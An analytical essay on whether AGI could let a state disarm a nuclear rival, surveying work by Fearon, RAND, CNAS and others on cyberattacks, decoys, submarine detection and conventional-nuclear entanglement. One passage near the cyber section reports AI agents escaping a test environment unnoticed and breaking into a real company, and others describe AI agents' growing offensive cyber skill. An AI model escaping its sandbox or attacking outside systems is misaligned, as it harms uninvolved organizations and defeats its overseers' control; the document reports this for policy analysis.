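Fearon argues that the effects of a cyberattack would probably be temporary. A rival whose communications failed would still have its weapons and could repair the links, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in the meantime. Malicious code could also damage the weapons themselves, as Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, and repairs might then take much longer. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond by isolating their systems more rigorously. For messages that have to travel by radio, they could add printed tables of random codes to strong encryption.

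But a temporary effect could be enough if the rest of the strike were fast. Winter-Levy says a cyberattack might delay a rival's response and give the attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers. He doubts, however, that the attacker could know in advance whether its code would work. The rival might mistake a test on its real network for the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to practice on a model of a network that the rival keeps secret.

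### Bombs that do not arrive by missile

A state that couldn't disarm its rival would need a defense that stopped nearly everything. Lalwani says the defender must detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thinks it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

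AI could help distinguish real warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable training data on decoys. Rivals have strong reasons to hide that data, and they could also stage missile tests to mislead the defender.

Fearon lists several ways to get past a better missile defense. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and so can weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit before coming down. If the defender learned to take control of missiles in flight, the attacker could program its missiles before launch and cut off all later contact with them, though Fearon admits this would be dangerous.

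A perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a bomb that came by truck or ship. States could release underwater drones near ports, hide weapons on the seabed or place small bombs in a rival's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and Fearon thinks this is partly a reaction to American missile defenses. He and Winter-Levy both point out that Ukraine smuggled conventional drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields in 2025.

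Smuggled bombs would be a poor substitute for missiles, however. Drug traffickers can lose some shipments and still make money, but a state that lost one bomb to a customs inspector would expose its plan and might start the war it wanted to prevent. Bombs abroad would be hard to guard and control, and they would deter a rival only if it at least suspected they were there. But Fearon's argument requires only that a government with excellent missile defenses still couldn't be sure that no bomb would reach its cities.

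### What Fearon concedes

Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a rival that did nothing in response. But he expects the rival to respond, at a speed that depends on its politics and its armed forces. He credits Andrew Lim with the suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes, beyond the reach of foreign navies, such as Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China. This might not work for China, because Lake Qinghai is only about 30 meters deep, and Pimpale's lidar satellites could see much deeper than that in clear water.

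Experts disagree about how useful an imperfect first strike would be. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would be of little use, because even if the United States destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, the remaining 10 percent could still devastate it. The US government has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

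If a rival had 300 warheads and AGI raised the share an attacker could destroy from 90 to 98 percent, the number that survived would fall from 30 to 6. A proponent of damage limitation would consider this a major gain, though it would still be far from a splendid first strike.

Fearon sees few situations in which the gains from a planned attack would be worth the risk, so he doubts that better odds would tempt a leader into one. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage also discuss this danger in the volume.

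Winter-Levy also concedes that states might preserve deterrence in dangerous ways, such as building more weapons or changing how they control them. For example, mobile launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to have accidents. Letting lower-ranking commanders order a launch better protects a government against losing its communications, but gives it less control over its weapons.

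Fearon concludes that two of Mitre and Predd's five problems, wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power, are not likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He gives no probability for either. He thinks governments should pay more attention to nonexperts who could make weapons of mass destruction and, to some extent, to instability. He says he has no considered view on the fifth problem, artificial entities.

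Fearon expects AGI to worsen two existing trends. Terrorists and other small groups are gaining access to more destructive weapons, and propaganda is making people trust each other and their governments less. He thinks Washington and Beijing might cooperate against the first, as Washington and Moscow did against the spread of nuclear weapons. Cooperation would be harder this time because the research behind such weapons also has enormous civilian benefits.

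### What a nuclear monopoly would achieve

If Fearon is wrong, one state might be able to disarm all its rivals. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a November 2025 essay for Perry World House that even this might not give it political control. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States had more than enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

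Weisiger doubts that a country with a nuclear monopoly would reliably win everyday international disputes, and he expects the obstacles to ruling the world to remain. AGI might even strengthen resistance, because people who suspected a message was AGI propaganda would be more likely to side with their own nation.

Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not use their early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate it. They also did not want to fight another war or look like the aggressor.

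These examples differ from the future Aschenbrenner describes. In Afghanistan the United States was trying to rebuild the government within limits its own voters would accept, and it never used nuclear weapons. A state that wanted a rival only to give up its AGI program could make a much smaller demand, backed by a much greater threat. Japan surrendered in August 1945, within days of two atomic bombings, although it was already losing the war and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. Weisiger therefore makes a good case that a state could not permanently rule other countries, but a weaker case that it could not win a single, enormous concession.

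### What a more capable AGI might change

Fearon bases his case on difficulties that people already understand, but AGI might find ways around them that people don't understand. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object to his remark that nobody can usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also compare people who wonder whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

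The gorilla comparison is a reason for uncertainty more than for alarm. If people can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, they can't foresee that it would succeed in a disarming strike either. Fearon doubted that trying to define an unimaginable threat would help anyone make policy, but he did not claim that such a threat was impossible.

A more specific reply is that AGI might simulate, probe and deceive better than the designers of today's nuclear forces expect. It could run millions of simulated strikes with realistic errors. It could spend years quietly probing a rival's networks and trailing its submarines, and each success would provide data about one part of the plan. It could also hide the whole effort, so that the rival never built the decoys or placed the bombs that Fearon is counting on.

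Simulations have replaced weapons tests before. For three decades after its last nuclear test explosion in 1992, the United States judged the reliability of its warheads using computer models and laboratory experiments. But those models drew on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and nobody has data from a disarming strike.

To succeed, this reply must refute Fearon's premise that nobody can reliably estimate a strike's chance of success without rehearsing all of it. The attacker would need good reason to believe that its tests of the parts had revealed everything that could go wrong in the full strike, including errors the rival had deliberately caused. Showing that AGI would find more submarines or write better malicious code is not enough, since Fearon already accepts that the odds might improve.

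In an AI Frontiers article, Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, challenges the separate premise that a threatened state can restore its security by hiding its weapons better or building more. If he is right about costs, the attacker could afford enough spare interceptors to survive more mistakes, though it still couldn't rehearse the strike.

Countermeasures could also fail if rivals adopt them too slowly. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether one state turns AI into a military advantage faster than others can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new interceptors or fleets of underwater drones, but they might not notice if AI suddenly made a state much better at interpreting intelligence it already collected. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid improvement in AI could change their conclusion, although they expect governments and armed forces to adopt new technology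 more slowly than laboratories invent it.

However, an attacker that struck within months, before its rivals could respond, would have less time to test its plan and would have to trust a system it had only just built. Weisiger warns that a newly deployed military AGI might have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. Spending years trailing submarines and probing networks could make the attacker more confident, but it would also give its rivals years to notice.

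## Whether AI could find or disable a rival's nuclear forces

Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike would be weaker if AI could locate every weapon or stop the rival's leaders from ordering a launch. The RAND researchers who have studied these questions are mostly skeptical that it could, because they think even a very intelligent machine would lack information that the rival was hiding. How much of that information AI could recover depends on whether it is looking for trucks, submarines or weaknesses in a computer network.

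### Four contests in which thinking is cheap

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026), Heitzenrater, Frelinger and five RAND colleagues, including Karl Mueller and Edward Geist, examine how warfare would change if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. They cover four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defense in cyberspace.

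Their model for the first contest is the Lanchester square law, which dates from around the First World War. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a detailed account of the report, gives the example of 300 advanced jets fighting 950 cheap drones, with each jet nine times as deadly as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

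The ninefold figure comes from the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that had roughly that advantage over the American P-51. Heitzenrater and colleagues think this is about as large an advantage as any country could get over a sophisticated rival. They also estimate that a country could buy 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental XQ-58 for the price of one of China's crewed J-20s. By the square law, each J-20 would then have to be about 22 times as deadly as a robot to keep up.

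The square law describes a battle in which both sides can find each other and the winner only needs some surviving forces. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power must leave it with few or no usable nuclear weapons. Cheap drones could help the attacker search for missile launchers, but the rival could make decoys in the same kind of factory that builds the drones.

The contest between hiding and finding matters more here. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect AI to help both hiders and finders, and think the fog of war might get thicker. They imagine "fog-of-war machines", which Mitre and Predd also wrote about, as software for managing deception. The software could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead, generate fake radio traffic, and deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. Armies have often relied on talented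 amateurs for their best deceptions, such as the phantom armies that misled Germany before D-Day. With AI, an army could plan deceptions systematically and run them all the time.

They also expect armed forces to keep letting local units decide how to carry out orders, because those units have information that headquarters lacks, however intelligent headquarters becomes.

Neither the abstract on the MIT Security Studies Program's page about the report (2026) nor ScienceBlog's account mentions nuclear forces. The examples are fighters, drones and tanks. The findings on hiding probably also apply to mobile missile launchers, which are large vehicles that try to avoid the same satellites and drones as tanks. They are less relevant to submarines, which hide from different sensors, and irrelevant to silos, whose locations are already known.

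### Why a better computer might not find the launchers

Geist made a version of this argument years before the RAND report. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that technologies of misdirection were winning, despite US military planners' decades-old hope that AI would show them everything on the battlefield.

Geist applied the idea to nuclear war in his 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He argued that when the enemy uses decoys, combining data from many sensors is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required can grow so quickly with the number of objects that even an extremely powerful computer might not finish in time.

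Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, loses sight of them, and photographs ten trucks in different places an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first set of trucks to the second. With 20 trucks there are about 2.4 billion billion. A computer can find the best match between two sets of pictures without checking every possibility. With three or more sets, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most experts believe none exists.

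Faster hardware helps little with such problems. If each added truck doubles the steps a method needs, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more trucks in the same time.

Geist and Alvin Moon addressed the general question of what even superintelligent computers cannot do in a 2025 RAND paper. Such limits come from mathematics, so they would apply to any machine, however intelligent it was and whoever built it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had used a similar argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to question whether AI could keep improving itself without limit. He pointed out that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and that more computing power will not change this.

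These results may have little bearing on a real search for launchers. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI, because it mainly concerns methods that must work on every possible case. Finding the shortest route through a list of places is also NP-hard, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found the best route through 85,900 points. Walsh accepts that AI often gets around hard problems with heuristics, shortcuts that usually work, but replies that for some problems even the best heuristics give poor answers.

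Geist needs to show that the attacker would face one of the hard cases. The launchers' owner can make a hard case more likely by choosing how many decoys to use and how to move them. But a country has at most a few hundred mobile launchers, and an attacker doesn't need a perfect solution if it has enough weapons to hit some wrong targets too.

A simpler version of the argument, which doesn't depend on complexity theory, is that an attacker can't distinguish a launcher from a decoy that looks the same to all its sensors. With 100 launchers and 1,000 such decoys, each object has about a 9 percent chance of being a launcher, and no amount of analysis can improve that estimate. ScienceBlog attributes the same point to the RAND researchers, saying that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have.

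The launchers' protection then depends on the decoys. A cheap balloon might look like a launcher in a photograph but not on radar. A better decoy would also have to give off the right heat, leave tracks of the right depth, and travel with the usual guards and fuel trucks. Each new kind of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive. Continuous surveillance would be worse for the launchers' owner, because an attacker that had watched a launcher since it left its garrison would not need to match one picture to another.

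The launchers' crews may also reveal their location through their habits. In *AI and International Security*, the OpenAI paper with the thought experiment about undersea sensing, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could work out secrets from unprotected information. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official whom they interviewed, worried about enemies finding US forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations." A launcher crew might prefer certain roads or refuel on the same day each week. Its own government could use AI to find these habits and then change them, if it acted before an attacker noticed them.

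### An illustration with 100 launchers

An example with invented numbers shows how much each of these difficulties matters. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one and a 95 percent chance of destroying each one it finds. The attacker then has about a 90 percent chance (0.95 × 0.95) of destroying any given launcher, so about ten survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.9025^100, or about 0.004 percent.

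To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers in the earlier example of a splendid first strike, the attacker would need to succeed against each one about 99.9 percent of the time. That would require about 99.95 percent reliability both in finding launchers and in destroying them. Even if AI cut the attacker's failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred, an average of one launcher would survive.

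Now suppose the country adds 1,000 perfect decoys and the attacker has 300 warheads to use against this force. If the attacker finds decoys as often as launchers, it sees about 95 launchers and 950 decoys. It can hit only 300 of these 1,045 objects, and about 27 of those will be launchers. It destroys about 26 of them, so about 74 launchers survive. The attacker's sensors work as well as before, but most of its warheads hit decoys.

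The decoys have to be very convincing to achieve this. If the attacker's AI correctly identified 90 percent of the launchers and 90 percent of the decoys it saw, it would produce a list of about 180 likely launchers, of which about 85 were real. The attacker could hit everything on the list once and use its spare warheads to hit most of it again. About 16 launchers would then survive instead of 74. The AI would have removed most of the decoys' value, but the attack would still fall far short of a splendid first strike.

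The country could respond by building more decoys, and the attacker by building more warheads. If the decoys are perfect, the attacker needs roughly one extra warhead for each new decoy, so the country has the advantage as long as decoys cost less than warheads. If they are imperfect, the country has to build several decoys to make the attacker waste one warhead.

A small force gets much less protection from its numbers. If an attacker had the same 90 percent chance of destroying each of a country's five missile submarines at sea, the chance that none survived would be about 60 percent. With only one submarine at sea, it would be 90 percent. Submarines make up for this by being much harder to find than trucks, so a technology that made them as easy to find as trucks would hurt a small navy more than a large force of launchers.

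### Submarines and a century of research

Pruet and colleagues' thought experiment imagines AI speeding up research tenfold from 2030, with undersea sensing as the example. They write that the example "was not purely speculative." Three NATO countries and Russia depend on their submarines being hard to find, and researchers have long been trying to use AI to pick out a submarine's signals from the noise of the sea and to combine different kinds of signal.

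One of these signals is magnetic, because a submarine's metal hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Detectors made from superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, can sense extremely small magnetic changes but must be kept very cold. AI is showing some promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Such materials could make it practical to use many detectors at sea. Pruet and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

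Physics also limits the gains from more sensitive magnetic detectors. Far from a submarine, the magnetic distortion it causes weakens with the cube of the distance, so making a detector a thousand times as sensitive would extend its range only tenfold.

As a rough illustration, suppose a detector can now find a submarine from 1 kilometer away. Each detector would cover about 3 square kilometers, so watching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometers, about the size of Canada, would take more than 3 million of them. If a century's worth of research made the detector a thousand times more sensitive, its range would be 10 kilometers, and about 32,000 detectors could cover the area. That would be a huge project, but the cheap manufacturing Pimpale describes could make it affordable.

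The illustration makes the attacker's task look easier in some ways. It assumes that natural magnetic noise from waves and currents doesn't drown out the weaker signal. It also leaves out the difficulty of getting reports back from undersea detectors, because seawater would block their radio signals just as it hinders sending orders to a submarine. But the attacker might not need to watch the whole area all the time, since it could try to follow a submarine after finding it near its home port.

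A tenfold increase in the pace of research would also help the side that is hiding. Pruet and colleagues themselves include coatings that make ships and aircraft harder to detect among the advances that could upset deterrence. A navy can test its own submarines against its new detectors and reduce whatever signal gives them away. The example is strongest for older submarines, which are harder to change.

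The tenfold rate is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how AI affects science and no sound way to project them. They cite Microsoft's goal, stated by its chief executive, of compressing the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, which is the same tenfold rate. They also cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could instead slow science, because accurate predictions from a flawed theory might keep researchers using that theory for longer.

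Undersea research also depends on sea trials in different seasons and water conditions, so tenfold progress would require faster trials as well as faster thinking.

Pruet and colleagues still give a good reason not to dismiss the example. Governments made their current defense plans when science moved at its historical pace. If AI speeds up research, continuing to assume that pace will be risky, even though it seems cautious. Pruet and colleagues also note that an AI in a data center might make an important discovery without any outsider seeing it.

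### When one flaw affects every launcher

In the calculations for 100 launchers, each success or failure was independent of the others. That assumption would fail if all the launchers shared a flaw, for example in their software or in the network that carries their orders.

Suppose the attacker in the first example, without decoys, also had a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that stopped every launcher from firing. The average number of usable launchers after the attack would fall only from about ten to about eight, but the chance of having none would rise from 0.004 percent to about 20 percent. A government that looked only at the average would greatly underestimate the added risk.

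Having different kinds of weapons protects against some shared flaws. If a country had silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and an attacker had an independent 20 percent chance of disabling each kind, the chance of disabling all three would be 0.8 percent. This protection disappears if all three depend on one flawed command network. Breaking into that network could then help an attacker more than any improvement in finding mobile launchers.

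### What AI has done to computer networks

Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025), scholars have debated for decades whether cyberspace favors attackers even without AI, and they lean toward thinking it does but have not reached a consensus.

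Heitzenrater and colleagues think attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one weakness in millions of lines of code. They think AI could begin to reverse this by helping people write code with fewer weaknesses. But defenders who use AI to watch their networks give attackers a new target, because anyone who took control of the AI could get into everything it protects. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise expects attackers to benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term, as AI makes intruders easier to detect.

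The short term could last a long time for nuclear forces, because governments are slow to replace the computers in their nuclear systems. The US Air Force, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019 in a network that carries messages to its nuclear forces. Better methods of writing software don't improve old code until somebody replaces it. However, old systems may have few connections to the outside world, and each modernization could add some.

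AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks has improved quickly. In September 2025, CNAS (2025) found that AI systems were only beginning to be able to carry out complex, multi-step attacks on their own. It argued that more capable systems could remove a major obstacle to using cyberattacks in war, the need for people to plan and coordinate them long in advance. This would matter for a disarming strike, in which any cyberattack would have to work at the same moment as the missiles.

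By 2026, some cyberattack tests were becoming too easy for AI agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* cites these results as a sign that ranges made up of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be so easy for AI that they no longer show further progress. RAND found something similar in its own tests with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

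RAND also saw one AI model build on another model's progress in breaking into a system, which saved time and money. A government that had only partly repaired a network after one intrusion could therefore face a faster and cheaper second one. It would also have more trouble telling who was responsible for each intrusion, and that uncertainty would be dangerous if the network belonged to its nuclear forces.

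In a more worrying case outside a simulation, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly secure test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people running the test did not know about the attack as it happened, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative. The case shows that AI agents can get past barriers that skilled engineers expected to hold, and can attack a real organization that was not part of the test.

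None of these results shows that AI could get into an isolated nuclear command system. On a passive range, nobody watches for intruders, changes passwords or disconnects machines, and the testers know there is a way in. RAND therefore wants future tests to include active defenders. The test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped ran on computers with some route to the internet, even if the agents weren't supposed to use it. A physically isolated network has no such route, so an attacker would need a person with access, a compromised supplier or some radio signal that the system accepts.

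Breaking into a rival's network would also be only the first step. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker succeeds by retrieving one piece of text from one system. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to block every channel through which leaders could send orders, at a chosen moment and without alerting anyone beforehand. It would also have to deal with forces that can act without new orders, such as British submarines, which carry sealed letters from the prime minister. Public tests don't measure the ability to do all this, and a state that had done it to a rival's network would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

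Isolating a system from the internet does not fully protect it either. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB drive, even though the plant was not connected to the internet. Its designers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. That was enough to delay Iran's enrichment work, but an attack that disabled the same share of a rival's missiles would leave almost nine-tenths of them ready to fire.

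## How conventional war could put nuclear forces at risk

Think tanks that write about AI and the survival of nuclear forces mostly worry about attacks that damage only part of an arsenal. Disabling a tenth of a rival's missiles would not disarm it, but it could still help start a nuclear war. In the scenario they describe, which does not require AGI, two nuclear powers fight a conventional war and AI helps each find and hit the other's forces faster. Some of the targets belong to the other side's nuclear arsenal, or seem to.

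Conventional war could put nuclear forces at risk through entanglement. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) use the term for weapons, bases, sensors and communications that nuclear and conventional forces share, and also for conventional weapons and missile defenses that can threaten nuclear forces directly.

In 1991, before the current interest in AI, the political scientist Barry Posen warned that large conventional attacks on nuclear forces could provoke nuclear use. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done much of the later work. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) focuses on satellites and other command systems that are far from the fighting but increasingly within reach of conventional weapons.

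### From a conventional strike to a nuclear alert

The risk to nuclear forces starts with an ordinary military goal. Armed forces want AI to sort through images and signals and pass targets to their weapons quickly. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 for surveillance, command and targeting systems. A military might buy such systems solely to find ships and aircraft.

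Some of the targets in a conventional war also serve nuclear forces. The same US satellites and radars that would warn of a nuclear attack also help defend against conventional missiles. Some American and Russian ports host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines. Nuclear and conventional communications overlap too. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear systems.

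Acton and his co-authors describe three ways in which American conventional operations could threaten Chinese or Russian nuclear forces, whether or not Washington meant them to:

- The United States might attack a system that has two uses. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so Washington might destroy one to protect its satellites. Moscow could take this as preparation for a nuclear attack.
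- A search for conventional forces might look like a search for nuclear ones. A country whose enemy is hunting submarines can't tell whether the enemy wants its attack submarines, its ballistic missile submarines or both. Underwater drones could make this worse, because a commander with no crew at risk may use them more aggressively.
- American forces might hit a nuclear weapon by mistake, for example because a nuclear missile looks like a conventional one.

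Cyber operations add another risk, because code planted only to gather intelligence can look like code meant to break the system. A government that found such code in a network serving its nuclear forces would have to guess its purpose.

The United States could also misread an attack. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that Chinese planners hope to defeat US forces by attacking the links between them, including satellite communications. China might blind an early-warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get past defenses in the Pacific. Acton and his co-authors point out that Washington might think China was trying to disable US homeland defenses. US leaders might also worry that without the satellite they could no longer track China's mobile missiles, and so could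 no longer limit the damage if the war turned nuclear.

A government that fears for its nuclear forces can protect them in several ways, most of which would alarm its opponent. It can send mobile launchers out of their garrisons, as it would before firing them. It can prepare to launch sooner. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes the Pentagon's judgment that in 2024 China probably made progress toward being able to launch a counterstrike on warning, before an enemy's missiles land. A government can also build more weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, and Erickson (2025) quotes its later estimate that operational warheads were in the "low 600s through 2024."

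China's nuclear buildup is weak evidence that AI causes such reactions. Stokes testified that Chinese experts worry about American AI finding their missiles, but suggested only that this could be one of several reasons for the buildup. Beijing was worried about American missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons before it was worried about AI.

### The DF-26

China's DF-26 has most of these problems. It is a truck-launched ballistic missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometers, enough to reach the American bases on Guam. Army Recognition's *China further menaces US carrier strike groups in the Pacific* reports that its crew can swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one in the field. The Pentagon says the missile can hit land targets and aircraft carriers, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a December 2025 report quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon also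 judged it "well suited" to carrying a low-yield nuclear warhead.

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have good conventional reasons to destroy DF-26s, which could sink US carriers and close US airfields. AI might help find the launchers, but if the missile looks the same with a nuclear or conventional warhead, even an AI that recognized every launcher could not distinguish the nuclear ones.

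Suppose China had 100 launchers in the field, 20 of them with nuclear warheads, and the United States hit launchers at random. The first ten hits would include at least one nuclear launcher about 90 percent of the time, and fifty hits would destroy about ten. Better targeting would make these losses happen sooner. They would occur even though no American officer had decided to attack China's nuclear forces.

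China's missile forces add to the problem because conventional and nuclear brigades can share a headquarters. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists three neighboring brigades under Base 61, headquartered in Huangshan. The 611 Brigade has DF-26s and a nuclear role, while the 613 Brigade has shorter-range missiles and no nuclear role. The 612 Brigade, less than 100 kilometers from the 613, has a nuclear role and may operate the DF-31AG, which can reach the United States. An American strike on the headquarters meant to stop the 613 Brigade from firing at Taiwan could also cut off orders to the two nuclear brigades.

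Losing every DF-26 would not disarm China. The missile can't reach the continental United States, but China has long-range missiles that can, and the Pentagon expects it to deploy 320 of them in three silo fields. However, the Pentagon also thinks China wants low-yield weapons for limited retaliation against military targets. If Chinese leaders saw those weapons disappearing, they might fear soon having to choose between doing nothing and attacking American cities. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Acton and his co-authors say that almost all Chinese analysts trust this promise, but that foreign experts are less sure it would hold if conventional weapons were destroying Chinese nuclear forces.

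### RAND's early warning

RAND made a version of this argument about AI seven years before Mitre testified about wonder weapons. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. RAND asked at most 50 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials, how AI might strengthen or weaken nuclear stability by 2040.

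The first workshop started from possible conflicts, on the theory that world politics is easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, China gradually matched the American and Russian arsenals. In another, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. Participants described each country's forces and looked for uses of AI that might interest that country.

At the second workshop, groups of participants discussed whether AI could track a rival's launchers well enough to threaten its ability to retaliate. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included a leading expert on AI that generates realistic fakes, thought states would always be able to fool such a system. At the third workshop, people who worked on policy discussed how they would respond to a rival with this ability. They suggested attacking its sensors and communications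 rather than the AI. If those systems also served the rival's nuclear forces, such attacks would create the danger that Acton describes.

Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A government can't inspect its rival's algorithms, so it has to act on what it fears they can do. If it expects those algorithms to improve, it may feel pressure to act early.

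They supported this with a RAND model of the hunt for mobile launchers. The attacker has to cover everywhere the launcher could drive while the weapon is in the air. A truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometers after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometers. After two minutes the area is only about 3 square kilometers. In RAND's model, an attacker firing Trident missiles with a ten-minute flight needed three 475-kiloton warheads, the largest on American submarines, to cover one launcher. An attacker firing cruise missiles with smaller nuclear warheads from nearby needed one or two. If the flight took only a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough.

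A president can threaten a conventional attack on nuclear forces more plausibly than a nuclear one. A conventional attacker also has to bring its forces close, where the rival can see them. Geist and Lohn suggested that states could agree, with verification, to keep weapons suited to such an attack a certain distance from each other's mobile launchers. That would be hard to apply near Taiwan, because ships and aircraft sent to defend the island would also be close to launchers in eastern China.

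Geist and Lohn's best real example of a reaction comes from Russia. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap many of its big silo-based ones, but it later began developing the Sarmat, a new heavy missile for silos. They think Russian leaders came to doubt that their mobile missiles would survive, and so turned to weapons they would have to launch while an attack was under way. They present this as an interpretation, and Russia had other reasons for wanting a missile that can carry many warheads, including American missile defense.

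The workshops collected expert opinion, which cannot show how governments would behave. Geist and Lohn also acknowledge that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the view that AI would change little may have been underrepresented.

### CNAS on China, then Russia

CNAS took up the subject in July 2023. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) identifies five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of war, or of nuclear threats, between the United States and China:

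- Many small improvements could together give China a military advantage.
- AI could affect the information leaders receive and the time they have to decide.
- Autonomous vehicles could cause accidents or provoke the other side.
- Surveillance and reconnaissance could improve.
- Command, control and communications could become faster and also easier to attack.

None of the five is specifically about nuclear forces. Stokes, the lead author, discussed them in his February 2024 testimony, partly adapted from the CNAS research. He said AI could combine data from many sensors to track mobile missiles and perhaps submarines, especially with better sensors such as quantum devices. He called this "still only theoretical" but thought it might be feasible in the medium term. He also warned that AI in command systems, together with AI-assisted attacks on them, could pressure leaders in both countries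 to use weapons before they lost them.

CNAS recommended limiting China's military AI, building better American military AI and negotiating with Beijing to reduce the risks. The second aim conflicts with the third, because better American surveillance would help in a conventional war but, according to Chinese experts, might also expose China's nuclear missiles. CNAS could reasonably reply that the United States can't give up tools it needs to defend Taiwan, but American negotiators would then have to reassure China about systems that the United States was still improving.

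CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which Stokes wrote with Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, adds Russia to the analysis. It sorts the risks into AI within nuclear command and control, AI's effects on the structure of the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks. The survivability of nuclear forces falls mainly in the second group, but entanglement can reduce it even if neither side's number of weapons changes.

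Stokes and his co-authors judge how dangerous a use of AI is by what role people play, whether the AI could become a single point of failure, and whether it favors attackers or defenders. A program that suggests targets to an officer, who checks them against other intelligence, scores well on the first two criteria. It could still put a rival's nuclear launchers on the target list if neither the program nor the officer could tell them from conventional ones.

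The report's main remedy for entanglement is to invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that make US systems more resilient. If China expected an attack on an American satellite to achieve little, it would have less reason to try. Washington could make these investments without an agreement, but they would not reduce Beijing's fear for its own systems. The report also recommends rules for keeping people involved in nuclear decisions, closer consultation with allies, and crisis management with both rivals.

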